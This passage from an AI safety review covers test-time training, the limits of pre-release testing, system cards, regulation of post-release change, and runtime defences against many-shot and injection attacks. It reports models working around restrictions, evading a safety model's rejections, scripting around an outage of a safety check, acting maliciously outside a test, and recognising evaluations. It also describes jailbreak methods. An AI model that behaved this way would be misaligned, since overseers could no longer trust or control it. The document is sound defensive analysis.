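### Training on a single request

Test-time training is an unusually clean way to test whether training itself weakens safety, because the only extra data can be the user's own prompt. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, gave seven open models 50 harmful requests, with ten attempts at each. When the models trained on the prompt, with no attacker involved, the average share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 4% to 17%. The table gives this percentage for six of the models. The first three rows show results from updating all the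 weights, and the last three show results from LoRA.

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 8 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 10 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2 | 0 | 24 | 20 | 22 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

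The effect is real but erratic in some small models. In three of them it peaked after one step and mostly disappeared with more training. The two large models barely changed. Each request accounts for two percentage points, so a shift from 4% to 8% means two more requests. A provider that fixed the number of steps in advance might see a smaller average increase than the 17% figure would lead one to expect.

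Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker could choose what the model trained on. Average success rates exceeded 90%, and the large models were vulnerable too. Antonelli and colleagues found no commercial service dedicated to test-time training, so they also tried a general fine-tuning service. There, training on the prompt alone produced no harmful answers from either of two models, but attacks with chosen data still succeeded. For now, this is a risk for anyone planning a test-time training service, not for ordinary chatbot users.

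### How far training resembles reading

If reading demonstrations works like a brief round of fine-tuning, the two should produce similar behaviour, and sometimes they do. Small sets of harmful examples overcame most of a small Llama 2 chat model's refusals, both in the prompt and in fine-tuning. Framing also matters in both cases. Insecure code that the user had asked for did not have broad effects, and neither did reckless advice labelled as something to avoid.

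In the closest comparison between prompting and fine-tuning, Betley and colleagues put up to 256 of their insecure-code examples in the context of the original GPT-4o and found no sign of emergent misalignment, although fine-tuning on the same collection caused it. The number of examples may explain part of the difference, since the fine-tuned model saw 6,000, and models trained on only 500 were much less misaligned. Examples in context can cause emergent misalignment in other models, as eight pieces of bad advice did in Gemini. But a developer can't rely on a long prompt to predict what fine-tuning on the same data will do.

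Harmless examples can also have different effects in fine-tuning and in a prompt. Fine-tuning on them weakened the refusals of a Llama 2 model, whereas Dai and Patel found that placing them alongside harmful demonstrations in a prompt made a newer Llama model refuse more often. Training on helpful answers changes the weights that produce refusals, and the training data may contain nothing to preserve that behavior. The contrast is not absolute, because the two experiments used different models and data, and agents that stored notes on harmless tasks also became less safe.

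The speed of the change may differ too. Shao and colleagues saw safety decline gradually during self-training, but collapse suddenly in the customer service agent that learned to grant refunds. They tested only one such agent, and they smoothed the self-training curves, which would hide small jumps. If the difference is real, regular testing should give more warning of a harmful series of weight updates than of a harmful stored memory.

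## What a pre-release safety test can and cannot show

Developers can repeat the safety tests before releasing a retrained model, but nobody can repeat them for every conversation, document and saved note the model reads after release.

### What a test estimates

A pre-release safety test estimates the average of u(θ, c), the probability that a model with weights θ gives an unsafe response in context c, over a distribution D of contexts. The estimate holds only for those weights and that distribution.

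Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of 3,000 passes is (1 − r)^3000. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate over the distribution the tests were drawn from is no higher than that. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

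Suppose the released model handles 10 million sessions, and 1% of them are of a kind nobody tested, such as conversations that draw on months of saved notes. If the model fails in 20% of those 100,000 sessions, that is 20,000 failures. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the tester's upper limit, even though the tester's arithmetic was correct.

In general, if w is the share of untested contexts, the overall failure rate is:

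R = (1 − w) · r₁ + w · r₂

Here r₁ is the failure rate in tested contexts and r₂ is the rate in untested ones. The test puts an upper bound on r₁ but not on r₂, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't change this. Three million passes would lower the bound on r₁ to 0.0001% but would not prevent any of the 20,000 failures.

Sampling test sessions at random from real use would make failures much easier to detect. Among 3,000 such sessions, about 30 would be of the missing kind and about six of those would fail, so the chance of seeing no failures would be about 0.25%. But before release there are no real sessions with the new model to sample, and sessions with an older model contain that model's replies rather than the new model's.

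Tests are rarely independent of one another. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test of political and social manipulation that generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If a model passed all 160 conversations and they were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 1.9%. If the conversations within a scenario always passed or failed together, there would effectively be only 16 tests, and the limit would be about 17%.

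Even with good sampling, a pre-release test cannot reliably measure very rare failures. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, and calls this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

### The model that OpenAI paused

In 2026, OpenAI let employees use a general-purpose model, trained to work on its own for very long periods, in a limited, monitored trial. The trial involved a kind of context that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, and the model failed in ways those tests had not caught. It sometimes worked around technical restrictions to finish a task, in one case after about an hour of trying, and the company paused access.

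OpenAI's staff then turned the observed failures into new tests. They reasoned that useful tests should match real tasks in variety and length, and found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in actual use. They trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sessions, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing. When they replayed a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity.

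OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gives no counts for the replay, and it notes that a replayed model might not attempt the unwanted action again, because its behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect.

The failures occurred partly because the model forgot instructions on long runs and partly because it kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. The forgetting is a problem of context, while the persistence is a disposition trained into the weights. A short test can miss either problem. Repeating an instruction may help if the model has forgotten it, but not if the model retains the instruction and puts the task first.

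It can be hard to tell which problem caused a failure. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the documentation for the benchmark it was working on called for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the documentation, perhaps because it lost track of the first instruction or gave more weight to the second. Either way, text it read during the task helped set its goal, and its persistence helped it achieve that goal.

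#### Fixing failures one at a time

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but criticised the repair. He argues that using real deployments to find problems works if the developer then fixes the underlying cause, but that if the developer only patches each symptom, a more capable model will find routes that nobody has patched. He doubts that the model had forgotten its restrictions and thinks its goals were overriding them. The account also doesn't explain how OpenAI would catch a kind of behaviour it had not anticipated.

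The statistics support part of this criticism. Tests built from incidents usefully add known failures to D, but they provide little evidence about contexts still outside it. If the developer also trains on those incidents, a good score may show only that the model has learned them.

One remedy is to write some tests after training has finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two such tests. In one, the model meets a warning or access restriction partway through a task. Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, a second model has just rejected an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Training could not have targeted either test directly, so these results are reasonable evidence that the improvement extends beyond particular incidents.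 But 19% is still high, even though most of the situations had low stakes.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the same card, shows how much such results can depend on context. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment with apparent internet access. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the rules forbade internet access more explicitly, the same model did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%), so a tester who used only that wording would have reported a rate thirty times lower.

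### What current system cards cover

A *system card* is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model. The September 2026 cards for Fable 5.1 and Astra describe tests that go well beyond single questions. Newer versions of both models have since come out, but the cards are a good guide to how the leading companies test long interactions.

| Test | Source of the earlier context | What the test leaves out |
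|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's multi-turn conversations | A Claude model plays a user from an expert's brief, and the tested model writes its own replies | Kinds of user that the experts did not think of |
| OpenAI's deployment simulation | Employees' real coding tasks, with one new turn at the end | The effect of the model's new reply on later turns |
| OpenAI's chained tasks | Seven or twelve tasks in one lasting environment | Work that continues for weeks or months |
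| OpenAI's simulated time budgets | A clock and a deadline up to a year away | The text that a year of work would produce |

Multi-turn tests reveal problems that single-turn tests miss. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 99.3% of the time with no system prompt. In longer conversations on the subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% (±14 points). The two tests use different prompts and standards, so conversation length doesn't explain the whole gap. But Anthropic's reviewers did see the model sometimes help before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relax a limit it had already set.

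Readers can't directly compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages because the companies use different units. Anthropic measures the share of conversations in which every reply was appropriate, while OpenAI measures the share of individual replies that were safe in its simulated mental health conversations. If each reply were safe 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies would still contain at least one unsafe reply.

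OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closest to sampling real use. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, and had Astra produce a new final turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large and the contexts are realistic, but the earlier turns came from a mix of models, so the simulation can't show what would happen over a session in which Astra had written every reply. OpenAI also warns that its employees' work differs from outside use, and treats the result mainly as evidence about internal risk.

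The chained tasks give a better idea of how risk grows during one long assignment. OpenAI developed them for *dots*, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle recurring work across email, Slack and other services. In each run, an agent completes a first task, five or ten related tasks, and a final one, and the limits of its authority change along the way. The user often doesn't announce the changes, so the agent has to infer them from records and earlier decisions. The share of runs with a violation rose from 8.6% with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten. The violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, were moderate, and none led to a severe breach.

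Some of that increase comes from the agent having more chances to fail. If a violation in any task counted and the risk per task stayed constant, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would become about 14% over twelve. The observed rate was higher, which would fit either accumulated context or limits that were harder to infer. A user who keeps an agent for a year will give it far more than twelve tasks.

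The simulated time budgets change the deadline without filling the context with a year of messages and notes, so they don't test such long use. Astra tried to get around a warning in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute budget and 15.0% with a one-year budget. This suggests that a distant deadline doesn't make the model more persistent, but OpenAI points out that the model may have engaged less with the task in the one-year setting.

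Real use can create context that a test with a fresh start would never contain. While monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that a near-final version had responded to an outage of a safety check by writing a script to work around future outages and saving the method as a reusable skill. Such events were very rare, but a saved skill can affect later sessions that begin normally.

Test results are even weaker evidence of how a model will behave after release when the model recognises that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much such awareness changes its models' behaviour.

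### The model or the whole system

A safety test can cover the model alone or the whole product, including its system prompt, tools, memory and monitoring. The choice can change which model looks safer. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful single requests, 1.7 points below Claude Opus 5. With the prompts Anthropic uses on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 reached 99.53%, a point above Opus 5.

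Some models also depend on their instructions much more than others. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A test without the policy would therefore be a fair guide to how Astra behaves in a product that includes it, but not to how Sol does.

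Testing the model alone produces one set of results that is useful to everyone who builds on it, and shows what could happen if a product's other protections failed. A test of the whole system is closer to what users experience, but its results can go out of date whenever someone edits the prompt, connects a new tool or changes the product's stored memory. Thousands of companies may build on one model, so its developer can't test all of their products in advance.

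It makes sense for the developer and the company that runs a product to each test what they control. The developer can test the weights in a wide range of contexts and publish how much the results vary, including the worst ones. The company can then test the model with its own prompt, tools and a realistic sample of memories. It can't rely on a good average from the developer alone. If it builds a mental health service on Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, the relevant figure for conversations about suicide and self-harm is 60%, not the 94% that Anthropic measured on claude.ai.

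Anthropic encourages companies that use its API to add safeguards through their system prompts, after finding that its own prompt greatly reduced failures in long conversations about child safety. This advice is sensible but doesn't settle who is responsible when a company ignores it. The company chose the context, so it should bear much of the responsibility for a failure that a reasonable test of its product would have revealed. The developer should still be responsible for weaknesses it knew about and did not disclose, because its customers can't inspect the training and may lack the means to run thousands of tests. Responsibility is hardest to assign when the harmful context comes from neither, such as when an agent saves a bad lesson from its own work.

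### Rules for change after release

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains rules for systems that change in use. Its strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The *provider*, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

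The Act makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Providers of these systems must also reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will fall under them only if their design later changes significantly.

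The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*. In its guidance on AI software, the FDA asks that the plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol.

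For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify which images to use, how to retrain the model, and how accurate the new version must be before hospitals receive it. The FDA's guidance also allows automatic changes and versions that differ between hospitals, so a plan could cover some kinds of learning that happen during use.

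#### Changes that no rule treats as a modification

Both arrangements work best when a change is a distinct event, with someone who decides to make it and a new version to test. Weight updates usually fit this description. A change held in context often does not, because it builds up through conversations and saved notes while the product keeps the same version number.

The wording of the EU's AI Act could be read to include these changes. A substantial modification is a change to the system, which arguably includes a memory store as well as the model's weights. The rule on feedback loops also describes an agent reading its own earlier output, but it applies only to systems that continue to learn, and lawyers could dispute whether a model with fixed weights and a growing memory does so. If it does, the provider can announce in advance that the product will save notes, but it can't easily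 determine how the product will perform after reading notes that don't exist yet.

The gap is clearer for general-purpose models, whose developers have had separate duties since August 2025. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies another developer's model can take on some of these duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A system prompt or a memory file uses no training compute. Even the 100 harmful examples that removed most of a small Llama model's refusals would fall far below the threshold. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether a change has made a model less safe.

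Monitoring duties are a better fit because they don't depend on a modification. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as they are in use. Organisations that use the systems will also have to monitor them, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. This monitoring could reveal a harmful change in context, but only if someone looks for it. The duties also don't cover most ordinary chatbots and coding agents.

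Between its fiftieth and sixtieth rounds, a simulated customer service agent learned to grant unjustified refunds. Its weights never changed, so a rule requiring a new test after each retraining would not have applied. A rule based on use could have required a test every ten rounds, with the agent's current memories in place, and treated a large rise in failures as a modification of the agent.

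## Safeguards that act while the model runs

Regular testing can catch an agent whose behaviour has changed, but by then the agent may already have done harm. Runtime safeguards try to prevent a harmful change, limit it or undo it. They can act on the prompt, the model itself, or what the product saves between sessions. A good safeguard also has to let the model learn what its users want it to.

### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

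The simplest defence is to add text to the user's message. Anil and colleagues tried two versions against many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0. The first put 20 harmful questions before the attack, each with a refusal that Claude 2.0 had given. The second put a paragraph before the attack warning that the question might be a trick but might also be harmless, and a one-line reminder of the model's principles after the final question. With 205 harmful demonstrations, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warning and reminder.

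The paper's main text gives these figures for requests about deception, but its appendix describes 256 questions from every category of misuse, so it is unclear which requests the figures cover.

The harmful demonstrations outnumbered the refusals by ten to one. A developer could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to keep enlarging a defence as the attack grows. The warnings did not have to be lengthened, and they kept the attack's success rate low at every length from 8 to 205 demonstrations. The team did not measure how often the warnings made Claude refuse harmless requests.

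### A single refusal after the question

Chen and colleagues found that one refusal can be enough if it comes at the end. Their defence, SafeEnd, follows every user's question with the same short exchange, in which a request to get around security checks is refused. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench. In the "gradual escalation" attack, the user starts with innocent questions and works up to a harmful one over several turns.

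| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, ten refusals in the prompt | Many-shot, SafeEnd | Gradual escalation, no defence | Gradual escalation, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 63.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 39.5 | 34.0 | 3.5 | 48.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | 4.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |

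The effect depended mostly on where the exchange appeared in the prompt. Many-shot attacks on Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time when the team moved the exchange to the start, and 42.5% when they moved it to the middle. The weak result at the start matches what Anil and colleagues found with their 20 refusals, which also came first. The effect of position may also help explain why their two warnings worked so well, since one followed the question, although they did not test the warnings separately.

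SafeEnd has only small side effects. It added about 0.05 seconds to a response from Llama and lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 78.1 to 77.8. On one set of harmless questions, Qwen's rate of unnecessary refusals doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

These results are promising, but some details need checking. Chen and colleagues label the table's many-shot figures as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they report Llama's 63.5% at 64 demonstrations and Qwen's 39.5% at 256. The undefended figures may therefore be each model's worst result. Oddly, SafeEnd also failed to stop a few many-shot attacks but stopped every attack of two more sophisticated kinds on all four models. An automatic classifier scored the responses and could have counted irrelevant replies as safe.

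The team's explanation for the effect also conflicts with how Llama and Qwen process text. They describe the refusal as a correction that moves the activations for the user's question back into the harmful region, where the model would refuse. But both models process text from left to right, so text added after the question cannot change the activations already computed for it. The refusal can only affect later activations, including those at the start of the answer. That would still be a good place to intervene, because safety tuning mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

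The added exchange is always the same, so an attacker could learn it and design around it. Chen and colleagues say that future work should test the defence against attackers who adapt to it, and that it may not replace safety training where a developer needs stronger guarantees.

### When demonstrations weaken a defensive prompt

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety instruction and a few example refusals work better together than either does alone. They used two short system prompts, both of which instructed the model to refuse harmful requests. The "role" prompt also described the model as a safe and harmless assistant, while the "task" prompt described its task as giving safe and helpful answers. The team then added three example refusals and tried six kinds of jailbreak. The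 table shows the percentage of safe responses on AdvBench.

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role prompt with refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu, 7 billion parameters | 84.3 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 86.5 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 79.0 | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 75.6 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
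| Qwen 3, 8 billion, with extended reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

The role prompt and the task prompt each made every model safer. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding demonstrations of refusals strengthens role prompts and weakens task prompts. The evidence that demonstrations weaken task prompts is much better than the evidence that they strengthen role prompts. The average gain reported for role prompts leaves out the reasoning model, which became far less safe, while the average loss for task prompts includes it. Across all five models, adding demonstrations lowered safety by 0.9 points with the role prompt and 8.7 points with the task prompt. Across all four datasets, the average losses were 0.9 and 4.0 points, with wide variation between models.

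Demonstrations with harmless content could also reduce safety. With the task prompt, three exchanges on subjects such as the capital of France lowered the older Qwen model's safety from 96.5% to 75.3%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to attention, arguing that the examples compete with the task instruction for it while the role instruction benefits from coming at the start. But both instructions came before the examples and were about the same length, so this does not explain why the examples would weaken one more than the other. The team tested only one wording of each prompt, and others might give different results. Until someone tests more wordings, a developer should test the complete prompt and not assume that the benefits of two defences add together.

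### Marking text as untrusted

A system message can also specify how the model should treat a particular block of text. Liu and colleagues tested this against the continuation framing that had made Gemini 3.1 Pro give reckless answers on unrelated subjects. They wrote user messages that contained harmful advice and an instruction to continue in the same style. In some messages, they also made the instruction look as if it came from the system. They sent each message once alone and once with a real system message that described the block as untrusted evidence.

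Without the system message, Gemini gave misaligned answers 53.3% of the time after financial advice and 49.5% after sports advice. When the messages claimed false authority, the rates were 40.0% and 56.2%. With the system message, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in any of the four conditions, which had 105 answers each. If the answers were independent, the true rate in each condition would be below about 3.5%. But the answers came from only 35 questions and three sets of advice, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

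The protective system messages made the model safer without stopping it from using facts in the untrusted block, and under one attack they helped it do so. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues hid a verification code in the block and asked Gemini to find it. With the messages, Gemini succeeded in all 64 attempts in every condition. Without them, one attack that tried to make it report the code as invalid cut its success to 15 out of 64.

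With tags around the untrusted text but no system message, the false-authority attacks produced misaligned answers only 13% to 16% of the time, but the direct attacks still worked almost half the time. Adding a system message that explained the tags reduced all of these rates to zero.

Liu and colleagues rightly do not call this a general defence. The system message labelled the source of the text and gave a high-priority instruction about how to treat it, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The team tested only Gemini, and the label may have less effect on other models, since Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its label. Liu and colleagues also tested only fixed attacks. An attacker who adapts, works over many turns or controls the system message might succeed. They recommend using the defence alongside content screening and strict limits on what tools can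 do.

A company that hosts a model can also delete the special turn markers from users' text, so that an attacker has to invent substitutes. Ackerman and Panickssery measured the effect on a small Llama 3.1 model after 48 harmful demonstrations. On one set of harmful questions, the share of appropriate answers rose from 56% to 99%. When the demonstrations were insults, the share rose only from 4% to 27% according to one AI judge, and from 3% to 46% according to the other. Someone running their own copy of the model can avoid this defence by leaving the markers in.

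### Training on harmful contexts

Ackerman and Panickssery's additional fine-tuning worked against attacks that used either real or invented markers. It flattened the many-shot curve, whose slope ordinary safety training leaves unchanged. With invented markers, it raised the share of appropriate answers after insults to 98% or 99%. The model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and its refusals in long conversations were more specific and helpful.

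The main drawback was a loss of quality in long, harmless conversations. When Ackerman and Panickssery had judges compare replies from the two versions of the model, one judge preferred the original in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned version in 22%. The fine-tuned model's replies were less explanatory and used fewer lists. The loss was modest, since the judges considered both models' replies appropriate and scores on a standard conversation test hardly changed. The researchers suspect that a larger and more varied set of harmless conversations in the training data would reduce it.

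In their main experiment, they trained the model only on the proper answer that followed each attack. In another version, they also trained it to predict the harmful answers inside the attack, hoping it would learn to tell the fake assistant from the real one. This flattened the curve even more, but they rejected it because they judged the risk of teaching the model to behave badly to be too great.

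Other training methods have had worse side effects. Chen and colleagues compared SafeEnd with MUSE, which trains a model on attacks spread over several turns. MUSE cut the success of many-shot attacks on Llama from 63.5% to 25.0%, but it raised the model's refusals of harmless questions on one test from 9% to 28%, a large increase for a defence that still fails against a quarter of the attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery's training had much smaller side effects, which suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal, although the teams used different tests.

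### Keeping activations within a normal range

*Activation capping* changes the model's internal state while it writes. Lu and colleagues designed it to stop a model from drifting too far from its usual assistant character, which they measure along the Assistant Axis. At each token, the method applies this rule:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is a unit vector in the direction of the axis, and τ is a threshold. The dot product h·v gives the activation's position on the axis. Despite its name, the method sets a floor on this position, at τ. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the rule adds 3 units of v, which brings the position up to 10.

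To choose the floor, τ, Lu and colleagues recorded 912,000 responses in which the models acted as themselves or played other roles. They set τ so that a quarter of the positions fell below it, which also put it close to the default assistant's average. Changing a single layer had too little effect, so they applied the rule to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3.

The researchers then tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the models to play a harmful character. It reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these attacks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, which means many would still get through. A success rate of 80%, for example, would fall to 32%. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best settings, so the results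 might be a little worse on new prompts.

Capped models could still play roles. Given the jailbreak that had made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, the capped model accepted the role but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The effect of capping on harmless fiction is less clear. A novelist may want a model to write as a ghost or a bitter hermit, and the four performance tests would not show whether capping made such characters bland.

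The threshold also depends on language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured Qwen 3's default state in 31 languages and found that it lay above the English threshold only in English. In the other 30, capping would alter the model's responses even when nothing had gone wrong, and the change would be largest in languages with the least text online. This is an inference from the activations, because Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model in those languages.

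The axis seems to transfer across languages better than the threshold does. Yoo and colleagues pushed the activations towards the assistant end of the axis during a role-play jailbreak in nine languages. At the strongest setting, clear help with harmful requests fell from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as an axis built for each language. A developer could therefore start by setting a separate threshold for each language.

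Changing activations does not help with every problem. Ackerman and Panickssery added vectors meant to help a model distinguish its own words from a user's, but the changes were either too weak to stop many-shot attacks or so strong that they disrupted the model's normal use of context. Such methods also require access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API has to rely on the developer to apply them. Lu and colleagues did not test any frontier or reasoning models, and they describe putting capping into real products as an open challenge.

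### Controlling what an agent remembers

The developer of an agent with persistent memory can control what enters the memory, what label it carries and how long each entry stays. The evidence for these controls is mostly indirect, because it comes from experiments designed to demonstrate the problem.

A filter that rejects harmful text could stop an obvious planted instruction, but it would not have stopped the harmless notes that led a household agent to plan to put a burning candle in a cabinet. To catch such notes, a filter would have to judge what they might cause in other situations, which is much harder. Limiting where a note applies may be more practical. The assistant that sent a user's insurance details to a friend was following its own rule for filling in insurance forms, and the rule would have done little harm if the system had retrieved it only for those forms. Retrieving fewer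 notes at a time should also help, since agents became less safe as they retrieved more.

A **provenance label** records whether a note came from the user, a web page, a tool or the agent's own reasoning, so a developer can find every note that came from a bad source. Labels are less reliable at changing what an agent does with a note. In Vaid's experiments, most agents still copied a teammate's cheat after reading that an audit had rejected it. Moving rejected work to a log that only people can read would be safer.

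**Expiry.** Deleting notes after a fixed time limits the damage from a bad note that nobody notices. But the simulated customer service agent learned within ten rounds to grant unjustified refunds, so deleting its notes after several months would have been too late. An agent can also copy an old lesson into a new note, which will expire later unless it keeps the original date. Expiry can also delete notes that are still important, such as a record of a user's allergy, which matters just as much after a year.

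**Resets.** Clearing the memory should restore the agent's original behaviour if its weights and instructions have not changed. The experiment that replaced GPT-4o's memories with padding supports this, because the agent then carried out harmful requests about as often as it had before it had any memories. But a full reset also removes anything useful the agent has learned. In *SEABENCH*, assistants that had updated themselves completed more of the test tasks than copies that had not, and a full reset would lose gains like these. Within a long session, starting a new context window is only a partial reset, because the summary may carry the drift across.

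**Rollback.** Restoring an earlier version of the memory loses less. If the customer service agent's developer had saved a copy every ten rounds, they could have returned to round 50 and kept most of its experience. Saved versions also make it easier to find the update that caused a problem. If one of an agent's 1,000 updates made it unsafe from then on, a tester can find that update in about ten checks by testing the version halfway through and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. Each check needs many runs because agents behave unpredictably, and the search can fail if several updates are harmful only in combination.

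Rolling back an agent's notes does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. If agents share notes, the developer also has to roll back every agent that copied the bad note. This requires a record of which notes came from which, as well as the old versions.

### Classifiers and monitors

Many products also run a separate input classifier, which checks for harmful requests or signs of an attack, and an output classifier, which checks the reply before it reaches the user. These classifiers can keep working after a long context has weakened the model's own refusals. But a classifier that checks one message at a time can miss harm that develops gradually, so some companies also monitor whole sessions, as OpenAI did when it restored access to its long-running model.

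Monitoring costs money, raises privacy concerns and sometimes interrupts legitimate work. If the monitor is a language model, the text that influenced the first model may also influence the monitor.

### Can a defence be selective?

The crudest defence against many-shot attacks is to shorten the context window. This limits how many harmful demonstrations fit in a prompt, but it also limits how much of a contract or codebase the model can read. More generally, anything that stops a model from learning from its context removes an ability people rely on. A selective defence would block only the learning that leads to harmful behaviour.

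To test for this, one can measure how much examples help the model with a legitimate task:

G = accuracy with n examples − accuracy with no examples

If the defence leaves G unchanged, the model can still learn that task from examples. If G falls, the defence has damaged in-context learning, even if the model does as well as before when it is given no examples. A benchmark whose prompts contain no examples would miss this damage.

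Ackerman and Panickssery came closest to running this test. Their fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a puzzle consisting of up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "odds" and "evens", with no explanation of the rule. This is good evidence that training can make a model resist harmful examples without making it worse at learning from examples in general.

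The other defences have weaker evidence on this point. Chen and colleagues measured mathematics, science knowledge, conversation and the use of long documents, which mostly do not require the model to learn a new behaviour from examples. Liu and colleagues used a verification code to test whether the model can find a fact in untrusted text. That test does not cover learning a style from the text, which their system message was meant to discourage. If a product marked everything a customer uploads as untrusted, the model might ignore the customer's own examples of how to write a report.

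A harder test would use legitimate prompts that resemble an attack. A moderator might give a model 200 labelled abusive messages and ask it to classify the next one. A security team might ask it to summarise a transcript of a successful jailbreak. A defence that reacts to harmful text in general could fail at both tasks. One that reacts to an assistant complying with harmful requests should handle the moderator's task but might still refuse the security team's.

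Selective defences are even harder to apply when nothing in the context is harmful. The household agent's notes made it better at finishing tasks but less likely to stop when a task was dangerous. In the same study, storing records of refusals reduced harmful actions but made agents complete fewer legitimate tasks. In such cases, it may be better to limit what an agent can do than what it can learn. For example, an assistant without access to a user's bank details cannot send them to a friend, whatever its notes contain.
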